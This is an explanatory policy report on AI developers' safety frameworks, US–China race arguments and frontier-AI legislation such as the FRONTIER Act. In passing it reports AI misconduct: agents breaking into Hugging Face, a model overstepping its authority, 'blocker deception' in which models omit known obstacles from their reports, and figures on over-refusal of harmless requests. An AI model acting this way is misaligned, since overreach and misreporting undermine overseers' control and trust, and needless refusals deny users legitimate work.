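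It is hard to say how common these problems are. Astra's 91.5 per cent refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests covers only requests the model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's September announcement included no refusal rate for harmless requests.

The missing figure matters because most users are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of every million security questions come from attackers, and that the model refuses 91.5 per cent of those. If it also refused 1 per cent of the other questions, it would refuse 915 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate for each malicious. That might be worthwhile if each refusal delayed a programmer by a minute and one successful attack could shut down a hospital, but it would not be if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

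Models can also refuse too much outside security and biology. One mathematician who used GPT-6.2 Astra said it "flat out refused" some of his requests at first but became useful after an update (Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). One user's experience doesn't show how common such refusals are, but it suggests that a company can sometimes fix them quickly.

Monitoring can interrupt a task even when the model has not refused it. When Astra's monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task can continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. This is a bigger problem for a business that runs agents overnight than for someone at a keyboard.

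Limits on who can use a model, like those on Astra's strongest security features, probably hurt small companies most. AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, only to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Google reports that this model produces 2.6 times more correct software fixes than larger commercial models. If that is right, a small software company without access has to defend itself with a much worse tool.

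### Are the costs growing?

The critics' case became stronger in 2026. Every training pause listed above happened that summer or later. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses took up about a third of the roughly ten weeks after it acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack, and its largest run stayed on hold after the first pause ended. OpenAI said that its new security controls had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and by November it acknowledged that its requirements were slowing releases.

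OpenAI has also warned that AI companies can't responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" because they haven't solved alignment and monitoring well enough, so critics can reasonably expect more pauses. Measuring the slowdown in calendar time also leaves out permanent burdens such as monitoring, which grow as companies run more agents.

Defenders can reply that the two pauses lasted a total of only about 7 per cent of a year, and that other research continued while the largest run was on hold. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could skip GPT-6.1 Astra because its last major release was less than a month old, and he thought new models were arriving too quickly anyway. A delay harms customers less when a better model arrives a few weeks later, but it does more harm if someone is waiting for a model that can help find a medicine.

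The defenders' claim that delays make models more reliable is harder to assess. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent on the alignment part of a test of professional work, compared with 9.3 per cent for the previous best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributed much of the gain to tasks in healthcare and insurance, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Overstepping its authority was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may have used the extra time well.

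The other fault was dishonest reporting, which may not have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found, in a section on "blocker deception" quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, said that none of its staff who tried GPT-6.2 Astra had switched back to it. They complained about its writing and its habit of stopping too early when building software. OpenAI had delayed the release by weeks, but customers did not necessarily get a more dependable assistant.

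## Would restraint by American developers hand the lead to China?

A delay of a few weeks matters more if a rival can use the time to catch up. For many opponents of AI safety frameworks, that rival is China. Marc Andreessen wrote in his June 2023 essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not.

According to the race argument, more capable AI gives a country a military and economic advantage, and Chinese developers will not stop when American ones do. On this view, if Americans hold back alone, they give up some of their lead, and the world still gets equally dangerous models a little later, from China.

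Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published its AI strategy, titled "Winning the Race". When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks reasoned similarly when he said American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform.

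Anthropic agrees with much of this. In a paper on how the contest might look in 2028, it argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying this autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic and the accelerationists disagree mainly about how cautious a leading country can be without losing its lead.

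### What would a lead be worth?

*The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard points out that a slightly better model isn't enough to win a war, which also takes factories, energy, engineers, logistics and allies. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

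His first point is weaker in cybersecurity, where the first country with a model that finds a serious flaw can exploit the flaw before anyone else knows about it, though that advantage lasts only until the other side finds and fixes it. His second point is harder for supporters of the race to answer, because the more decisive they think AI will be, the worse it would be to win with a system that nobody can control.

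### Anthropic's collective-action problem

Anthropic used the race argument to justify rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. It now says that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

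In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause had always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception considerably, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

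The rewrite therefore changed Anthropic's starting point more than its principle. The company used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a commitment it won't follow. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have forced it to stop.

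Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stops work sends a much stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports that came with it. They argue that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly answers them by proposing legislation that would limit the speed of AI development.

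### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a developer's commitments depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has put three in an appendix to its policy.

The first applies if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the commitment does not require it to let a competitor overtake it.

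The second clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic must then do at least as much to reduce risk as those competitors, and delay until it does. Under the third clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

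Neither duty to delay covers the case at issue in the race argument, where several companies approach the threshold together and at least one is careless. Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic said in its 10 November filing for a stock market flotation that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Anthropic may therefore satisfy the first half of the first clause, which covers models it will develop imminently. The second half is much harder to satisfy because the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, often only a few months apart.

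Outside evaluators suspect that Anthropic was slow to anticipate this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic still moved the training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The appendix allows the company to be more cautious than its clauses require, but a later chief executive could more easily skip a delay that rests on the chief executive's judgement than one that is mandatory.

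OpenAI's clause only loosens its requirements. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stricter. The embarrassment of announcing the change should discourage OpenAI from using the clause lightly. Still, a single careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards to slightly above that rival's.

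Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 framework. It presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some developers used them. It added that its own use of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, but it did not say how many companies would be enough.

These clauses cover Chinese rivals as well as American ones. The claim that the frameworks restrict American developers no matter what China does fits Anthropic's 2023 policy better than the current texts.

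### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this estimate measures the gap between the United States and China only indirectly, because Chinese companies can also keep models closed and American companies also publish weights. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the countries more directly and found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. It tested them only on cyber tasks, so its estimate may not hold for biology or AI research.

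Mathur reports that Amodei puts the general gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Amodei has a reason to prefer a high estimate, since a longer lead makes his proposed slowdown look less risky.

The table shows how much of a lead a pause would use up if every leading American developer stopped and China continued at full speed.

| Length of pause | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
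|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 35% | 20% | 12% |
| Six months | 150% | 86% | 50% |

A two-week pause like OpenAI's last summer would still leave America ahead on all of these estimates. A six-month pause would put it behind on the lowest estimate and only about a month ahead on the middle one.

The figures exaggerate how much of America's lead would be lost if one company paused. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, Anthropic and Google could keep working, and America's lead depended only on the company that was furthest ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is more likely to help OpenAI than a company in Beijing. The race argument is therefore much stronger against an agreement that binds every American developer than against one company's framework.

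Amodei wants such an agreement. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide that time without sacrificing America's lead. But if American developers took a year longer to reach those levels and China did not slow down, the delay would erase even a 12-month lead. His plan works only if China also slows down, either by agreement or because it lacks the means to go faster.

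The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He would also protect models better against theft and distillation.

### When the follower copies the leader

A six-week pause by American developers would shorten their lead by a full six weeks only if Chinese developers made all their progress on their own. Anthropic says that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models through thousands of fake accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*. If half of a Chinese developer's progress came from copying American models, and the copying stopped when there was nothing new to copy, the pause would shorten the lead by only three weeks. In practice,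 the lead would shrink somewhat more, because the developer could keep learning from older models for a while.

The effect of restraint also depends on what the American company holds back. If it stops training, its own progress stops, but if it finishes a model and keeps it from the public, or from customers it can't identify, its researchers can still use the model while rivals have a harder time copying it. Many of the measures in the frameworks restrict access in this way. However, Anthropic has an interest in portraying its competitors as copyists. If it overstates how much they copy, Chinese progress is more independent than Anthropic claims, and a pause in training would give up more of the American lead.

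An American developer could lose its lead to theft even if it never paused. Suppose that it is 26 weeks ahead and that a Chinese rival would catch up by stealing its weights. If the developer does not pause and the chance of theft is 40 per cent, its expected lead is 15.6 weeks. If it stops for six weeks and improves its security enough to cut that chance to 10 per cent, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a 20-week lead, so its expected lead is 18 weeks. On these numbers the delay helps America in the race, and it would still help if the original chance of theft were anything above about 31 per cent.

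A real thief would get one finished model without all the knowledge needed to build the next, so theft would do less damage than in this example and justify a shorter delay. But the example still shows why it is odd for a nationalist to object to guarding weights. Anthropic has used some of its time to improve security, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and, it says, finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It can't promise to keep out the most capable states, since RAND's researchers thought nobody could yet do so.

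Self-improving AI would strengthen the race argument. If AI research doubled in speed at the leading company, six weeks of work there would bring as much progress as 12 weeks did before, so the company would lose more progress by giving up six weeks than it does now. A rival without such a system would also fall further behind each month. But this is also the stage at which safeguards are most likely to fall behind the models, which is why Amodei wants to slow it down.

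### Does restraint reduce the danger?

The claim that American restraint only moves the danger to China is hard to apply to accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and better controls at OpenAI would have made the attack less likely regardless of what anyone in China was doing.

How much restraint reduces misuse depends on the size of the American lead, because that lead is the time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model. If that model is due next week, American safeguards achieve very little. Someone who thinks China is right behind can therefore argue that restraint is both harmful and useless. But someone who thinks America is far ahead has to accept that a short delay does little harm and may do some good.

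The argument is most convincing against a long or permanent halt by Americans alone. Other developers would eventually build the same systems, possibly with less care, and American companies would have less influence over how they did it.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments on safety teams, testing and transparency. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations.

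These examples count against the idea that Chinese developers don't care about safety. They are much weaker evidence that China would match an American pause, because a company can test its own model before publishing it without agreeing to stop when an American rival does.

Beijing responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay, calling his plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But in that essay Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres outside China. China was rejecting a plan designed to keep it behind, so its response does not show how it would react to an offer of equal restraint.

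Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next round of talks due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, suggests that one likely use of the channel would be to discuss an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to raise. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either country to make concessions.

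Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the talks to go beyond incidents. He has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that, in a speech on 10 November, he said both sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

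Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China said there would be more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. At the regional summit that day, Trump said America opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on security risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

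This suggests that China's conduct is partly open to negotiation, which the race argument tends to rule out, though it doesn't commit either country to develop AI more slowly. If the two countries learn to compare safety tests, they will also be better able to check each other's compliance with any later limit. An American developer would still be unwise to plan on a Chinese pause, because neither government has offered one.

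### Racing China and selling it chips

If a few weeks of safety work would put America's lead at too much risk, selling China the hardware to go faster seems hard to justify. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad. Even so, with such a large shortage, a Chinese developer that built a model as good as an American one could probably run far fewer copies of it.

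Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, opposes a slowdown. He argues that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true for a while, but a Chinese company can use Nvidia's chips to train a better model while its suppliers develop replacements.

The administration has not settled on a policy either. On 16 November it announced that non-American companies would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms could not use them through data centres there. The same week, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer designs will have overtaken them. A few days earlier, Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long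 to restrict some of Nvidia's sales.

Anthropic's position is more consistent, since it wants both to slow frontier AI development and to limit chip sales. This position also suits the company, because the chip limits fall hardest on its Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls.

The difficulty for Amodei is that the controls that would let American developers slow down without losing their lead also make China less willing to join the slowdown. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the new rule, and Beijing could do so by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America. The ban's suspension expires later in November, according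 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

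## Have voluntary frameworks led to licensing laws?

Many accelerationists expect voluntary safety frameworks to lead to government licensing. They predict that a few companies' practices will become the industry standard, that legislators will make that standard compulsory, and that officials will eventually decide who may release a model.

The last step matters most when the government does nothing. A developer with only a legal duty can still release its model on schedule, but if it needed a licence, an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model for months by not replying.

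### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could take licences away. He also wanted independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers.

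That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published "Frontier AI Regulation", the white paper that Jeremy Howard attacked in his essay on open models. They called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to set standards, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance. They also discussed the option of requiring a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one.

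Anthropic also openly wanted its policy to lead to law. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Dario Amodei described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of them into systems of testing and auditing.

Critics therefore don't need to suspect a hidden plan to turn company policies into law. But Amodei was talking about tests and audits, while the clearest calls for licences came before any company had a framework. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led Altman's hearing, also published an outline for licensing AI models shortly before Anthropic's announcement, so the frameworks can't have created the demand for licences. Altman has since changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

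### How frameworks became compulsory

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated developers of frontier models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and hire an auditor every year, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would not have needed anyone's approval, but the attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were.

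A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which omits the ban on risky releases and the audits. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who disclose safety concerns, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes.

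Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks gives those developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI has a separate document for California's rules, so the state may not be able to enforce the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version drops the ban. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

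In both states, legislators voted to limit which models companies could release, and the governor stopped them. Illinois has since added a stricter check with Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of whether developers comply with its safeguards. The audits start in 2028.

Journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI shaped the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. This is close to what the critics predicted, except that the companies asked for duties they could mostly meet already.

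The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those who sign its safety chapter give regulators a framework and a report on each model, and usually have outsiders evaluate the model. They don't wait for approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

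Under California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would have certified models. Certification would have given a developer a better defence if someone sued it over harm the model had caused. A developer could still have released a model without certification, but the bill was an early proposal for having the government approve inspectors who then judge the companies, an idea that has since reached Congress.

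### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Its definition of catastrophic risk begins with almost the same words as the one in California's code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Both cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

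The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. There was still no comprehensive federal law by 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

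| | Status, early December 2026 | Main size threshold | Publish a framework | Follow it | Report incidents | Outside audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
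| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | 10²⁵ calculations | To regulators; public summary where needed | Yes | Yes | Usually an outside evaluation | No, but regulators can have a model withdrawn |
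| FRONTIER Act | In committee | 10²⁶ calculations, plus $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but an official could suspend a model |

The California and New York laws make no exception for open-weight models, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The European law exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

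### A licence for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would divide developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that most kinds of incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would have to be reported even if they harmed no one.

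Large developers would also have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. Only the verification organisations would need a government licence.

An auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, while a verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company that promised only one weak test and ran it would pass the audit but could fail the verification. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It therefore counts benefits, which accelerationists have long complained that safety rules ignore.

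Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical judgements to specialists instead of writing today's standards into law. He is mostly right, but the bill also requires a new Commerce official to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Through those requirements, the official could influence where companies set their capability thresholds without another vote in Congress.

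*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns of a shortage of licensed inspectors. It compares the scheme to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. But a developer could release a model while waiting for its next assessment, whereas a bridge usually can't open until it has been inspected. Developers also don't have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the department licenses one with room for a client. A shortage would be more serious for a company that qualified later, because it would have only 90 days to find an inspector before risking fines of up to $1 million a day.

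Large developers would also have to register and pay a fee before they could develop or release a frontier model. This requirement resembles a licence, but developers would only have to provide details such as addresses, owners and contact information, and the bill doesn't let the department reject a registration because a model seems dangerous. The bill would still create a list of companies that may legally operate, and a later Congress could add conditions for being on it.

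Officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation, but would need a new law to lower them and include smaller companies. King thinks this is a mistake, because better algorithms may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing. He also objects that a company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figures to count as very large. A start-up that spent $15 billion before earning anything would have only the duties of the lowest tier.

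The middle tier, however, would include some companies that California exempts. A developer that earned $20 million and spent $400 million in each of three years would have $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over the period, enough to count as large. Its yearly revenue would be only 4 per cent of California's threshold.

### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could order the suspension or restriction of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could stop the model's release, its development or its internal use by its developer.

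1. The Secretary makes a preliminary judgement and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

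A model could therefore stay off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. A court could not review the provisional order until the final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Forty-five days is a long time in this industry, where OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

The word "imminent" also restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. The bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage is less than a hundredth of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This wording could give a Secretary who disliked a model wide discretion to act against it.

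An order could also allow a company to sell its model only with particular safeguards, such as certain filters, and the Secretary could renew that condition every 90 days. For that company, this would be much like a licence with conditions. But the Secretary would have to single out a model, give reasons and defend them, while every other developer could carry on without asking permission.

The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an informal demand made for that reason. Someone who fears political control of AI might therefore be safer with this law than without it, although the limit would not apply to restrictions imposed for other reasons.

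### Would it reach open models?

Advocates of open models have more to fear from the emergency power than other developers. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order against a model would also cover any version that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights and was working alone would probably not have to stop using them, so an order would be fully effective only before the weights were published. That would give a Secretary worried about an open model a strong reason to act early, while a closed model could go on sale first because its developer could withdraw it later. The power could therefore work more like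 a permit requirement for open models than for closed ones.

The bill also gives open developers only a partial defence based on marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A rival's open model that gave the same answer would not qualify as such a source. A developer might still argue that the rival model's help was "publicly available", because the definition of weapons assistance does not cover publicly available help.

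Small companies that build on open models face some uncertainty as well. The compute total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a start-up that adapted a very large open model might become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report at release and disclose incidents, though it would not need a framework or an audit. Congress could remove this uncertainty by counting only the compute a company used itself.

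### The opposite complaint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks the bill leaves companies with too much power. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that a developer with a strong incentive to release a risky model would still decide whether to release it. It credits the sponsors for letting the government halt a release.

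ARI is right about the usual case. If a verification organisation found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company would have to reply and publish a redacted report, but it could still release the model. The verification rules impose fines for failing to hire a verification organisation, give it access or answer it, but not for ignoring its advice. If the organisation saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the government could intervene only after that.

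ARI also objects to how the bill overrides state law. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The ban would take effect immediately, although the market for inspectors could take years to develop. The July bill sets no time limit on the override, whereas a June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

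The override is one of the bill's attractions for opponents of licensing. It would bar states from requiring certification "or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, so it would apparently stop them from setting up their own licensing systems for catastrophic risk. Opponents could lose that protection under a revision that Trahan outlined on 19 November, which would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

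Her revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. If officials could do this without an emergency, this power would be a bigger step towards licensing than the power to suspend a model. Cautious developers would want to know before a release that the department was satisfied, even though they would not need its approval.

### The bills that would require permission

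Some members of Congress already want to go further. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless its developer took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Publishing an open model would count as a release, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and violations would cost $1 million a day. The developer would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, though it still could not release the model without dealing with the government first.

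Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. His colleague Pramila Jayapal has proposed a full licensing system, in which AI companies would have to renew federal charters every ten years and the government would test high-risk systems before release. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, which would include all the leading American developers, so their futures would depend on a vote by politicians.

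None of these proposals has become law. Their prospects have improved since the summer because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though it is unclear what form the party's AI policy will take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Even a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "only the first step" in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

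### Did the frameworks cause this?

The accelerationists were right that voluntary practice would become a legal duty. A legislature could hardly have ordered companies to publish and follow safety frameworks if nobody had written one. Audits and verification also depend on frameworks, because inspectors need a document to check.

The link from frameworks to licensing is much weaker. The bills closest to licensing rely on government tests and charters, which would work just as well without company frameworks. If companies abandoned their frameworks, Hawley and Jayapal would probably find it easier to win support. In 2024 and 2025 the frameworks may have helped opponents of licensing by giving governors something milder to sign.

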